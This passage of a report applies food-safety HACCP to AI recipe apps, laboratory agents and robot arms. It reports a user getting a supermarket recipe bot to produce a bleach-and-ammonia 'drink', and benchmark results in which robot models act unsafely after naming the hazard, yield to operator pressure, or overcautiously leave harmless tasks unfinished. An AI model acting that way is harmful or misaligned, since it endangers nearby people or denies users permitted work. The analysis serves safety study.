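# Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) for AI systems that produce recipes, chemical procedures and robot actions

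## What HACCP is and which AI outputs are in question

Hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP (pronounced "hassup"), is a method food producers use to keep their products from making people ill. A producer lists the hazards in its process, chooses the steps where it must control each serious one, and sets a measurable limit at each of those steps, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Staff take the measurements, act when a reading misses the limit, and record what they did. In HACCP, a hazard is something that could cause harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

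Some AI outputs now lead to physical events. Chatbots write recipes that people cook, software writes chemical procedures that laboratory equipment runs, and models generate plans that robots carry out. HACCP is an attractive candidate for controlling these outputs because it deals with physical harm and has been used for decades. But it was developed in factories that make the same product the same way every time, and an AI system may never produce the same output twice.

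### Why testing the finished food was not enough

Testing food before it ships isn't enough to show that it is safe. The test usually destroys the sample, so a producer can test only some of the food, and contamination is often rare and patchy enough to be missed.

Testing a sample of a finished batch can easily miss contamination. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 chicken patties and ten of them carry *Salmonella*. If a technician picks 60 at random and tests them with a perfectly accurate method, the chance of finding at least one contaminated patty is about 6%. (If a batch of N patties contains k contaminated ones and the technician tests n, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (1 − n/N)^k, which here is 0.994^10, or 94%.) To raise the chance of detection to 95%, the technician would have to test, and so destroy, about 2,600 patties, more than a quarter of the batch. If only one patty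 were contaminated, the technician would have to test 9,500.

Producers need confidence in every product that leaves the site, but end-product testing "cannot provide such assurance", according to *Introduction to Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2023), a training text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The alternative is to control the process. If every patty passes through an oven that reliably kills *Salmonella*, the producer doesn't have to find out which patties were contaminated.

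The Pillsbury Company, NASA and the US Army's laboratory at Natick, Massachusetts, developed HACCP in the 1960s to make food for space travel microbiologically safe. *HACCP Is Dead*, an essay from the Institute of Food Technologists, points out that vomiting or diarrhoea in a space suit in zero gravity would be life-threatening. By the usual account, testing to NASA's standards also used up most of each production run. So the partners, with Howard Bauman leading at Pillsbury, analysed each food for hazards and then looked for a point in its preparation that would prevent or eliminate them. They excluded any food that had no adequate control point. Heating was sometimes sufficient, and irradiation was often the default.

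HACCP was first presented publicly at the National Conference on Food Protection in 1971, and a course for inspectors followed in 1972. Parts of the industry adopted it because, IFT notes, it provided more safety for less money than sampling and testing did. Regulators later began to require it. In the United States, according to Oregon State University's *Beginners Guide To HACCP*, the Food and Drug Administration requires it of seafood and juice processors, and the Department of Agriculture requires it of meat and poultry plants. In Ireland, the legal duty dates from 1998 and covers every food business, according to the country's food safety authority, FSAI (2023).

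The international reference for HACCP is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (CXC 1-1969), from Codex Alimentarius, the joint food standards body of FAO and the World Health Organization. Codex adopted the original hygiene text in 1969, two years before HACCP's public debut. The seven principles that now define HACCP had become the standard by 1997. The current edition is from 2022.

### Good hygiene comes first

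Before a factory sets critical control points, it needs what Codex calls prerequisite programmes: cleaning, hand hygiene, safe water, staff training, traceability and other general good practice. According to Codex, "HACCP application will not be effective without prior implementation of prerequisite programmes".

HACCP needs prerequisite programmes such as cleaning and disinfection, partly because a control protects food only at the step where it acts. Heat kills the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* in the product, but a dirty surface further down the line can contaminate the product again. The hazard analysis also depends on these programmes, because under Codex guidance the team estimates how likely each hazard is on the assumption that they are running. If they exist only on paper, the estimates are wrong.

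FAO also warns that where general hygiene is weak, producers end up writing hygiene matters into the HACCP plan, which adds critical control points. The extra points make the plan harder to manage, so it may protect people less well. HACCP works by concentrating attention on a few steps, which is possible only if other measures control hazards at the rest.

Some businesses do not need a critical control point. Codex accepts that good hygiene may be enough for them, and that some hygiene tasks deserve extra care without becoming critical control points. It gives the example of a meat mincer, which needs stricter cleaning if the meat will be eaten raw or lightly cooked than if it will be cooked thoroughly.

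### The seven principles, and a plan for a chicken patty

Codex has producers do some groundwork before they apply the principles. They assemble a team with the right mix of expertise, describe the product, and state who will eat it and how. They draw a flow diagram of every step, from raw materials to dispatch, and then go onto the factory floor to confirm that the diagram matches what really happens. The seven principles follow:

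1. Analyse the hazards at each step, decide which are significant, and identify measures to control them.
2. Determine the critical control points (CCPs), the steps where control of a significant hazard is essential.
3. Set a critical limit at each CCP, with evidence that meeting it controls the hazard.
4. Monitor each CCP by scheduled measurement or observation.
5. Write down in advance the corrective action for a deviation, meaning a failure to meet a critical limit.
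6. Validate the plan before use, and verify during operation that it is working.
7. Keep documents and records of all of this.

A hazard is "significant" if, without control, it is reasonably likely to occur and to cause illness or injury, so that controlling it is essential. Codex has a decision tree to help choose control points.

Take a fully cooked chicken patty. The factory receives raw chicken, minces it, mixes in seasoning, forms the patties, cooks them on a belt that runs through an oven, then chills and packs them. Mincing spreads bacteria from the surface of the meat all the way through, so browning the outside is no protection. The part of the plan that deals with *Salmonella* could look like this:

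| Part of the plan | Entry for the patty |
|---|---|
| Hazard | *Salmonella* surviving in the centre of the patty |
| Step (the CCP) | Cooking in the belt oven |
| Critical limit | At least 74 °C at the centre |
| Monitoring | An operator probes the thickest patties in every batch |
| Corrective action | Hold the batch; re-cook or destroy it; find and fix the cause |
| Check | A supervisor reviews the readings and has the probe calibrated |
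| Record | Batch number, time, temperature, initials, any action taken |

The 74 °C limit and the outline of the controls follow a sample plan for a cooked chicken line in *The Smart Way to Meet All 7 HACCP Principles with AI*, a page by the software vendor IONI. The limit equals the 165 °F that official advice gives American home cooks for poultry, and it is based on measurements of how fast heat kills bacteria.

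Suppose the probe reads 71 °C on batch 14. Codex treats a missed limit as a sign that the line has probably produced unsafe food, so the operator moves the batch to a marked holding area without judging whether 71 is close enough. Because the operator probes only once per batch, the factory also has to work out how much other product the fault could have affected, perhaps the last patties of batch 13. Someone finds that the belt was running too fast, slows it down, and confirms that the next patties reach the required temperature. The factory recooks batch 14 or throws it away, then logs the reading, the cause and what happened to the food.

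Codex usually prefers physical and chemical measurements for monitoring because they are fast. A thermometer takes seconds, while culturing a sample from a patty to test for *Salmonella* takes days. Laboratory testing is still used for verification, and the factory can send off samples occasionally to confirm that the system works. Codex says that someone other than the person who monitors should do the verification. Validation happens before the plan starts, when the factory needs evidence that 74 °C at the centre is enough for this product.

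A full plan would have more rows. Spore-forming bacteria can survive cooking and grow if the patties cool slowly, so chilling may be a second CCP. A broken mincer blade can leave metal in the meat. A competent team can still finish the list of hazards, because the factory makes one product along one route and the team can walk the whole route.

### From an AI system's output to a physical event

A generative model is software that has learned statistical patterns from very many examples and uses them to produce new text, images or other data. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A single model serves many purposes, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) mentions research, coding and drafting. The same model can also write a recipe, such as one for a marinade.

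An agent is a generative model with tools attached, such as a web browser, a database or a machine's control interface. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that a chatbot answers questions one step at a time, while an agent receives a goal and works out how to reach it. They warn that an agent with incomplete instructions or boundaries can take actions that nobody foresaw or authorised.

Designers decide how much an agent may do without asking. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that sorts through faults in the electric power systems of a fleet of autonomous service vehicles and recommends remedies. It can also carry out some actions itself, but only those that people have approved beforehand, within narrow limits.

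An AI output can cause physical harm only when a person or machine carries it out. Who or what does this matters for each output, because a control has to sit somewhere between the output and the physical event. This report tests HACCP on three invented cases, one each for recipes, chemical procedures and robot actions.

In case (a), an app writes a chicken recipe and a home cook follows it, using their own pan and judgement. In a 2025 PwC survey cited in *Cooking Up Risks* (2026), 47% of respondents were comfortable using generative AI for meal planning. A cook may notice that a cooking time looks far too short, but may also skip the line about 74 °C because they have no thermometer. The company behind the app sees neither and has no control over the cutting board or the fridge, so it cannot run the prerequisite programmes that a factory relies on. Its position is closest to that of a firm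 selling raw chicken, whose last control is the cooking instruction on the label. Codex warns that poor product information can lead to illness even when hygiene earlier in the chain was adequate.

Case (b) is a laboratory agent. A chemist asks it to dilute a compound to several strengths and warm each sample for half an hour. The agent writes the procedure and converts it into machine commands to draw up and dispense specific volumes and hold the heating block at a set temperature. The laboratory's control software passes the commands to a pipetting robot and a heater, which carry them out without anyone having to read the procedure first. If the agent puts the stock solution's concentration in the wrong unit, every sample may be a thousand times too strong, and a temperature above the solvent's boiling point can burst a sealed vial. In a self-driving laboratory, where software also chooses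 the experiments, the chemist may not have asked for this particular run.

The laboratory controls its prerequisites, such as maintaining the heater, labeling the reagents and training the staff. The flow diagram is harder, because a HACCP team draws the process and confirms it on site before production starts, but this agent writes a new process for each request. The team could still draw the parts that stay fixed, such as the route every command takes through the control software to the heater.

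Case (c) is a robot arm that carries a hot pan from a hob to a counter while a person works beside it. An AI system generates the path, and a motion controller converts it into motor currents many times a second. No human reviews the path before the arm moves. The person at risk may not have requested the movement and may step into the way at any moment, so a path that was safe when generated can be dangerous a second later. The remaining ways to prevent a burn are to check the planned motion before the arm moves or to use an interlock, a device or rule that stops the arm from moving in an unsafe state.

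A human supervisor is a weak substitute at that speed. Coglianese and Crum recount a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. The person responsible for taking over was allegedly watching television on her phone.

### AI inside a food plan, and a food-style plan for AI

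Nearly all the material that a search for "AI" and "HACCP" finds is about using AI to run a food producer's HACCP plan. One example is the FSA Science Council's *Recommendations to the FSA*, which advises Britain's Food Standards Agency. The Council sees promise in real-time hazard detection, automated document checks and predictive risk modelling, but it wants AI only to support decisions, with humans accountable for them.

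The hazard in such a plan is still in the food, and the AI's role is roughly to take measurements and keep records. *Risks of AI Driven HACCP Monitoring in Animal Source Foods* (2026), from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes how this can fail when faulty sensors report wrong temperatures without triggering an alarm, or when models fill gaps in the data with statistical guesses. In one case, a monitoring system missed a break in the cold chain. Human inspection caught it, at a cost of €16,000 in lost production, and without that inspection the food could have reached the market. EFSA also points out that HACCP documentation requires a traceable reason for each decision, which a deep learning model does not supply.

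When HACCP is applied to an AI system, the hazard arises through the system's own output, such as a recipe that leaves a chicken thigh undercooked or a chemical procedure that bursts a vial. The control points lie between the model's output and its physical effects. This overlaps with the use of AI in food-safety plans if, for example, a patty factory used a model to monitor temperatures. The factory's food plan would then depend on an AI output, and the factory would need some way to show that the model can be trusted, much as it calibrates a probe.

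Very little work applies HACCP in this way. About ten searches of the web and of research preprints, including one in Japanese and one in Chinese, turned up no HACCP scheme for a generative model or an agent, though a company may have an unpublished one. The application of HACCP to the recipe app, the laboratory agent and the robot arm is therefore original analysis, and no food or AI authority has endorsed it.

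Two papers about AI draw on food regulation, though neither sets out a plan with control points. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, argues that algorithms will eventually need regulation, as food and drugs do. It compares them to traces of lead in food, which are too small to notice in any one meal but harmful over years. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) uses European meat safety as an example of risk-based regulation, including the rule that farmers and abattoirs must share information about hazards with each other.

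Other engineering methods have been applied to AI more than HACCP has. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several for systems built on language models, including failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what happens if each component fails, and the hazard and operability study, which systematically examines a process for ways it could go wrong. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts system-theoretic process analysis, which is used to find unsafe control actions across a whole system, including its people. These are all ways of finding hazards, whereas HACCP also sets out in more detail the daily routine that follows, which involves taking readings, comparing them with limits and holding batches that fall outside those limits.

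*Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*, a blog post on berthub.eu, proposes applying that routine to computer security as a "digital HACCP". It argues that buying security products does not make a network safe, just as buying good refrigerators does not make a kitchen safe. People must also do the right thing continuously and measure that they do it. For example, a kitchen must check its hot food every four hours or label it with a discard time, and a kitchen that does neither has broken the rule even if the food is hot enough. A food business also cannot plead that its process is too complex to monitor, an excuse the post says the computer industry gets away with. The post is informal and does not deal with AI, but a laboratory agent whose steps nobody logs would not meet its standard.

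The closest serious proposal is from Coglianese and Crum, who argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to prescribe fixed rules, or "guardrails". They prefer a "leash", a law requiring each firm to write its own plan for finding and monitoring risks, act on it, document it and possibly open it to outside audit. Lawyers call this management-based regulation. Food safety is one of their precedents, and they cite a fall in foodborne illness after HACCP requirements took effect as evidence that the approach can work.

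Coglianese and Crum's description of HACCP is accurate but incomplete. A regulator lets the patty factory write its own plan, but the plan includes a limit of 74 °C, which is a very rigid guardrail. Coglianese and Crum allow for this, since they expect firms on a leash to install their own guardrails. They also think it reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same performance test as any other brake, but they expect such tests to be much harder to apply to generative models because the uses vary so widely. The three cases here are narrower, and each involves something measurable: the temperature at the centre of a chicken thigh, the setting on a heating block, or the distance between a pan and an arm.

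## Hazards: finding them and deciding which matter

"Hazard" has a narrower meaning in food safety than in everyday speech. Codex Alimentarius uses it for a biological, chemical or physical agent in food that could harm someone's health, such as *Salmonella*, a cleaning chemical or a sliver of metal. A dirty knife isn't a hazard in this sense, though it may introduce one. The same hazard can pose a high risk in one food and a low risk in another.

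Whether a hazard in a food is significant depends partly on how people will use the food. A shop can sell raw chicken that carries some *Salmonella*, because buyers will cook it. The same bacteria in a patty that people eat straight from the packet could make them ill.

When a chicken thigh is undercooked because a chatbot's recipe gave the wrong cooking time, the hazard in the narrow food-safety sense is the *Salmonella* that survives, and the wrong cooking time is why it survives. Codex guidance is to record both the hazard and its cause in specific terms, such as metal from blades that broke during chopping. This practice is also useful for AI. From an entry such as "sealed vial bursts because the agent set the heater above the solvent's boiling point", the laboratory knows to compare the heater setting with the boiling point, whereas "the model may make mistakes" gives it nothing to check.

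### From a product description to a worksheet

A HACCP team describes the product in detail before listing any hazards. For the chicken patty, that means the ingredients and allergens, acidity, water available for microbes to grow in, heat treatment, packaging, shelf life, and how the factory stores and ships it. The team also considers who will eat the patty. If hospitals buy it, the factory may need tighter controls or more frequent checks, because patients are more vulnerable.

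The next step is to draw the flow diagram, which has to show water and packaging as well as the main line from raw chicken to box. If broken patties go back into the mincer, the diagram has to include that loop, because old meat can get into new batches that way. Someone who knows the line then checks the diagram against what staff do at all stages and hours of operation, since the night shift may work differently.

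The same steps can be applied to the laboratory agent from case (b) if the laboratory limits what the agent does. The description might cover procedures that dilute and warm samples of forty listed compounds, using one pipetting robot and one heating block. The users are trained chemists. If students use the agent too, the laboratory can't assume that the user would spot an error. The diagram runs from the chemist's request through the written procedure and the machine commands to the dispensing and heating. Someone confirms the diagram by comparing it with logs of the commands that reached the machines, including those from unattended overnight runs.

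Codex provides a blank hazard analysis worksheet with five columns. The entries below are invented, and a real plan would have many more.

| Step | Potential hazard and its source | In the plan? | Why | Possible control measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe app writes the cooking instruction | *Salmonella* survives in a chicken thigh because the stated time is too short | Yes | Raw chicken often carries it, and nothing after cooking removes it | Tell the cook to reach 74 °C at the centre |
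| Laboratory agent calculates a dilution | Toxic solution is a thousand times too strong because the agent used the wrong unit | Yes | A chemist handles the samples afterwards | Compare the result with a maximum strength for that compound |
| Laboratory agent sets the heating block | Sealed vial bursts because the temperature is above the solvent's boiling point | Yes | Glass and hot solvent can injure anyone nearby | Cap the temperature for each solvent |
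| Robot arm carries a hot pan | Burn, because a person steps into the path | Yes | People work beside the arm all day | Stop the arm when someone comes close |
| Robot arm sets the pan down | Chipped tile, because the arm lowers the pan too fast | No | It is very unlikely to hurt anyone | None needed in this plan |

The "No" needs a reason as much as the other answers do. Codex lists the scientific support for excluding a hazard among the documents a business should keep, so a later reviewer can check the reasoning and disagree with it. The chipped tile also shows how narrow HACCP is. It protects health, so a food-style plan would not record a robot ruining a worktop or a phone. A company that wanted to prevent such damage would have to widen the definition of a hazard.

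### Uses that nobody intended

A hazard analysis has to cover a product's intended use and any other uses its maker knows about. Codex gives the example of a dry soup mix. The packet says to add water and cook it, but many people stir the powder into a cold dip. Cooking would kill any *Salmonella* in the powder, but the dip is never cooked, so a producer that knows about this use can't rely on the cooking instruction.

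The best-known AI case of this kind involved a recipe app that the New Zealand supermarket chain PAK'nSAVE launched on 8 June 2023 to help customers use up leftovers. Customers entered at least three ingredients and the tool generated a recipe, according to PAK'nSAVE's announcement, *Savey Meal-bot* (2023). Staff at one store had already made leftover chicken fried rice and a coconut banana bread pudding. Supermarket News' *AI Versus The Consumer* reported that the tool ran on GPT-3 technology, which was already a few years old.

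That August a political commentator, Liam Hehir, asked the bot for a recipe that used only water, ammonia and bleach. Gizmodo's *Supermarket AI Offers Recipe for Mom's Famous Mustard Gas* reports that it produced an "Aromatic Water Mix" and described it as a refreshing non-alcoholic drink. Mixing bleach and ammonia releases chloramine gases, which can kill. The headline is wrong to call this mustard gas, and Gizmodo corrected the article. Users found that the bot also accepted glue, cat food and "ant poison flavored jelly".

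The parent company, Foodstuffs North Island, told Gizmodo that some people had used the tool "inappropriately and not for its intended purpose". Users saw a notice that no human reviewed the recipes and that the company didn't vouch for a meal being "suitable for consumption". In a statement to Newshub for *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023), the company also cited rules against items that aren't ingredients. Users had to confirm that they were at least 18 and would use the tool only to produce recipes, and the company promised to keep fine-tuning its controls. Either the rule against non-ingredients was already in force when Hehir typed in bleach and didn't work, or it was added afterwards, in which case a member of the public had done part of the company's hazard analysis.

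The tool stayed online until March 2025. According to PAK'nSAVE's retirement notice, it had 144,000 visits and produced about 88,300 unique recipes. The notice does not list safety as a reason for the closure.

Anyone who has run a public website with a free text box could have guessed that people would type in cleaning products. PAK'nSAVE may not have known this in June, however, and the soup-mix rule covers only *known* unintended uses. Annotators of *Incident 594* in the AI Incident Database also class the episode as misuse, because a user would have to enter inedible things on purpose. Hehir was testing the bot and had no plans to drink the result. But the supermarket was unusually well placed to prevent the problem, since its own catalogue already separates food from cleaning products and the tool could have accepted only the food items.

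Old food may have been a more important hazard than the bleach. People are unlikely to drink a bleach cocktail by accident, but the tool was meant for cooking old food, and its announcement describes ingredients forgotten in the fridge. Cooked rice can contain spores of *Bacillus cereus*, which survive boiling. If the rice sits warm, the bacteria grow and can leave a toxin that frying doesn't destroy. A hazard analysis of leftover chicken fried rice should therefore cover how long the rice has been out and at what temperature, which the customer's list of ingredients doesn't include.

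The recipe count also complicates the phrase "reasonably likely to occur" in the definition of a significant hazard. Suppose that one recipe in 10,000 had told the cook to do something dangerous. That is very unlikely for any single recipe, but 88,300 recipes would include about nine dangerous ones. A factory can estimate likelihood for a product it makes by the million. An app's operator has to decide whether "likely" refers to the chance per recipe or per year, and for a serious hazard the yearly figure is more sensible.

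### Why the model alone can't have a hazard analysis

The Savey Meal-bot at least had a stated purpose. The language model underneath it had none, and this is the main difficulty in applying HACCP to AI. The argument goes like this:

1. A hazard analysis needs a described product, a stated use and a known process.
2. A general-purpose model has none of these. It can write a marinade or a dilution procedure, and its developer doesn't know which stove or heating block will be at the other end.
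3. So nobody can complete a hazard analysis for the model alone.
4. An application built on the model can have all three, if its operator limits what goes in, what comes out and which machines can act on it.
5. So the analysis has to be of the application.

The first premise follows almost directly from the definitions. Whether a hazard is significant depends on the intended use, so a team that has not defined the intended use can list hazards but has no basis for deciding which are significant.

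A flour mill can have a HACCP plan even though its customers turn flour into thousands of different foods and some people eat the dough raw. This doesn't contradict premise 2, because the mill's hazards, such as metal or mould toxins, are physically in the flour when it leaves, so the mill can look for them there. A model's text contains nothing comparable. "Heat to 90 °C for half an hour" is harmless advice for water in an open beaker but could burst a sealed vial of acetone, which boils at 56 °C, so somebody has to know what is being heated to recognise the hazard.

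The mill example does suggest a role for the model's developer, though. Codex expects a food to come with enough information for the next business in the chain to use it safely. A developer could likewise tell application operators which physical tasks it tested the model on and how the model failed.

Premise 4 is weaker than it looks, because some applications are much more bounded than others. A team could finish a list of hazards in an afternoon for an arm that only moves pans in one kitchen, but not for a household robot that takes any request. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind report on its robot models, describes the commonsense safety constraints of places where people live and work as "innumerable", with examples such as a box that is too heavy to lift or a spill that makes a floor slippery. For a robot like this, listing the application's hazards is nearly as hard as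 listing the model's.

### Grouping outputs by type

An AI operator may not need to analyse every output separately. Codex lets food companies group products that have similar characteristics and processing steps, use one flow diagram for several products, and break a complicated operation into modules, so a company with hundreds of products doesn't have to write hundreds of plans from scratch. An AI operator could perhaps do the same by analysing "poultry recipes" or "dilutions" once and applying the result to every output of that type.

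This works for some hazards. Nearly any recipe for chicken pieces has the same *Salmonella* hazard, and heating the centre to 74 °C controls it whatever the sauce. A laboratory could treat all dilutions of its forty compounds as one group and set a maximum concentration for each compound.

Foods are grouped because they share hazards and a process, but AI outputs that look alike may share neither. For example, a rule for poultry recipes would cover leftover chicken fried rice but miss the toxin that can form in the rice. Codex gives a similar warning about grouping hazards. Bacteria that form spores need different controls from those that don't, so a plan that treats "bacteria" as one hazard can lead to the wrong control.

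Robots show the problem more clearly, because a safe and an unsafe action can be the same movement. In *HazardArena* (2026), a robot arm learned five kinds of task, such as handing something to a baby, from safe examples only. When it was then given unsafe instructions with the same structure, it completed 39.6% of them, against 46.0% of the safe ones, so most of its skill had carried over to the dangerous versions. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut unsafe completions to 0.4% and left safe ones about the same. A plan with one entry for "hand an object to a person" would not have distinguished the safe version from the unsafe one.

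Grouping is still useful if the operator groups outputs by hazard and process. Groups of robot actions need to specify the objects as well as the movement, and groups of recipes need to specify the storage history as well as the ingredients. The operator also needs a rule for outputs that fit no group, such as refusing the request or having a person review the output. A food company rarely needs that rule because it knows what it is making before it starts.

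### Can models find the hazards themselves?

If people can't list every hazard in advance, a model might be able to identify the hazards in each recipe, procedure or plan as it comes up. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for laboratories and robots.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, answering 86.55% correctly. When the models had to name the hazards in a scenario without a list to choose from, the top score was 67.85%, from the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

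GPT-4o-mini's lead came largely from writing longer answers, which were more likely to include the hazards on the experts' list. When Zhou and colleagues required exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o overtook it. This matters to a HACCP team because a very long list can contain every real hazard and still be of little help in choosing the few that need control. The models were also better at naming the most common hazards (70.31% on average) than at saying which incidents were most likely (56.35%) or how someone might operate the equipment improperly (52.91%). The last two tasks are closer to what a team must judge when deciding whether a hazard is significant.

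*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the work, describes how most of the models became less accurate when they could draw on official safety texts, apparently because correct but general passages distracted them from details of the scenario. It also criticizes the use of older models. This criticism is fair, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and its scores are weak evidence of what a current model can do.

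*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 164 laboratory tasks built from photographs taken by a robot's cameras. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on multiple-choice questions but 53.7% when it had to find the hazards and plan a safe response in its own words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 77.1% to 52.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus from 74.9% to 48.6%. People fell only from 92.0% to 87.3%. A multiple-choice score is therefore a poor guide for an operator choosing a model to help with hazard analysis.

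A model with a low score may still do as well as a person. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) contains 756 expert-written questions about what is happening in an experiment and what to do next. The top three models were Claude Opus 4.7 with 45.8%, GPT-5.5 with 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41.9%. On a subset of 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, about level with the five PhD-level participants, who averaged 45.9%, and above the five undergraduates, who averaged 31.0%. The test covers laboratory judgement in general, not only hazards, and ten people are a small comparison group. Still, a newer model may well be ahead of the PhD-level participants.

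### Robots that notice the hazard and act anyway

Models have for some time been good at recognising everyday physical dangers described in text. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) turned injury reports from American hospitals into a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. In one scenario, a three-year-old has put a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. In the text scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. With video instead of text, GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 40 percentage points and Claude's by 27. The models did badly at respecting a particular robot's limits, such as by pointing only to objects its arms could safely lift. Even the best model broke the stated limits in 38.6% of cases.

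In July 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for planning robot tasks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear, and that it beats other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people. The company also released a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that it tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the software that moves the robot, and whether it asks for human help when unsure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the benchmark leaves out faults and disturbances that occur at particular moments during a task. A person stepping into the path of the arm with the hot pan is one such disturbance.

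Two benchmarks from November 2026 tested newer general-purpose models on full tasks, where each action changes what the model sees next. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In one, the robot has to put a cup on a coaster with a laptop in the way. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell to put there, so nobody could have listed the hazard from the initial scene. Harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92% across three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Those figures include near misses and property damage, so the rates for HACCP hazards alone would be lower.

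The other benchmark tests separately whether a model notices a hazard and whether it acts on it. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless but the scene contains a hazard. In one task, an operator asks the robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but the sample records show that one item is a *Salmonella* culture and that the fridge is for reagents. Each model got the same information in several forms, from a written question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm.

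Across all six models, the share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the written version to 47% in the simulator. The whole increase came from three models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10%. The individual figures are rough, because there were only eleven tasks, all in simulation, and the models ran on a low reasoning setting, but the rise appeared in every task.

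In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the danger before it acted. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, then poured it anyway because the operator had asked, and mentioned the gas in its report. The older Savey Meal-bot gave no sign of recognising bleach as a problem. In a factory, writing "*Salmonella*" on the hazard worksheet protects people only if a later step, such as running the oven hot enough, acts on it.

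The GPT models, by contrast, avoided nearly all the dangerous actions but were too cautious with harmless tasks. When controlling the robot step by step, GPT-6 Astra left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6.1 Sol left 20%. Many of these tasks involved disposing of harmless liquids, and the model stopped to ask which waste container to use. Some of the failures came from the simulator, and Alt grants that a little caution is defensible. But if a plan lists every liquid as a significant hazard, staff will soon ignore it. In the step-by-step tests, every model either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the dangerous episodes or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks unfinished.

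Claude Fable 5.2's mistakes came mostly from a different cause, pressure from the operator. When it controlled the robot step by step, it followed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 episodes, but it gave in 54 more times after the operator pushed back. A reassurance was usually enough, such as a promise that the culture would only be in the fridge until morning. None of the operator's replies added any information about the hazard. In a HACCP plan, a hazard stays significant until the evidence changes, even if a supervisor is impatient.

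### Chatbots as members of the HACCP team

A more modest use of AI is to help people write the plan, and food businesses are already trying it. *Can ChatGPT Reflect Professional HACCP Judgments?* (Konstantinidi, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 90 Greek professionals, mostly from catering and hotels, with those of ChatGPT running GPT-4.1 to the same questionnaire. The model answered 30 times in each of five roles, such as auditor and kitchen worker. It rated the barriers to HACCP and readiness for digital tools significantly higher than the professionals did.

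The questions asked for opinions, such as whether staff turnover makes HACCP harder or whether HACCP improves a business's reputation, and didn't require people or the model to find a hazard. The model also rated almost everything highly, with an average of 4.5 out of 5, so it was bound to agree with people wherever they also gave high ratings. Konstantinidi and colleagues treat its averages only as a reference point from one set of prompts. Similar ratings wouldn't show that the model has the same judgement as someone who has run a kitchen, and an older model's ratings are even weaker evidence about current models.

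*Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?* (Hamlett, 2026), a University of Idaho bulletin, reports a more relevant test, in which ChatGPT wrote three prerequisite programmes: a supply chain checklist, a pest-control programme and an internal audit programme. Using ChatGPT saved time, but the drafts contained enough mistakes that an expert had to review them carefully. That may be worthwhile for a company that employs a food safety expert. The small businesses most tempted to use a chatbot often have no such expert and would have to find someone outside to check the draft.

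## Control points: where a hazard can be stopped

After listing the significant hazards, a team must choose its critical control points (CCPs), the steps where control is essential. The Codex Alimentarius defines a step as any stage from raw materials to final consumption, which includes cooking in a home kitchen.

A prerequisite programme lowers the chance of many hazards at once, while a CCP controls a named hazard in a particular product, so their failures usually call for different responses. If the patty factory's cleaners miss a wall, the manager sends them back and usually leaves the patties alone, but if the oven heats a patty to only 71 °C, the factory has to hold the batch. Some cleaning failures can also make the food itself unsafe, such as failing to clean between products with different allergens.

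Factories also make many checks that are neither. Weighing the patties ensures that customers get the amount they paid for, but doesn't protect them from illness. A supervisor who reads the temperature log after the shift is verifying the CCP, but is too late to stop an undercooked patty at the oven.

A laboratory agent also needs ordinary checks, such as checking that each procedure is in the right file format. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes an agent that made assumptions, such as that a balance didn't need zeroing, instead of asking the scientist. The resulting protocols were "structurally valid but semantically imprecise", so they would have passed a format check.

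A model's general safety training is closest to a prerequisite programme. It makes many kinds of bad output less likely, but it doesn't target a specific hazard, such as heating a particular vial.

### The four questions

An older version of the Codex text included a decision tree for finding CCPs. The 2020 edition dropped it, and a revised tree followed in 2022, as HACCP Mentor's *Revised CCP Decision Tree adopted by Codex* recounts. The team takes one significant hazard at one step and answers these questions in order:

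1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? If yes, the step is not a CCP. If no, go on.
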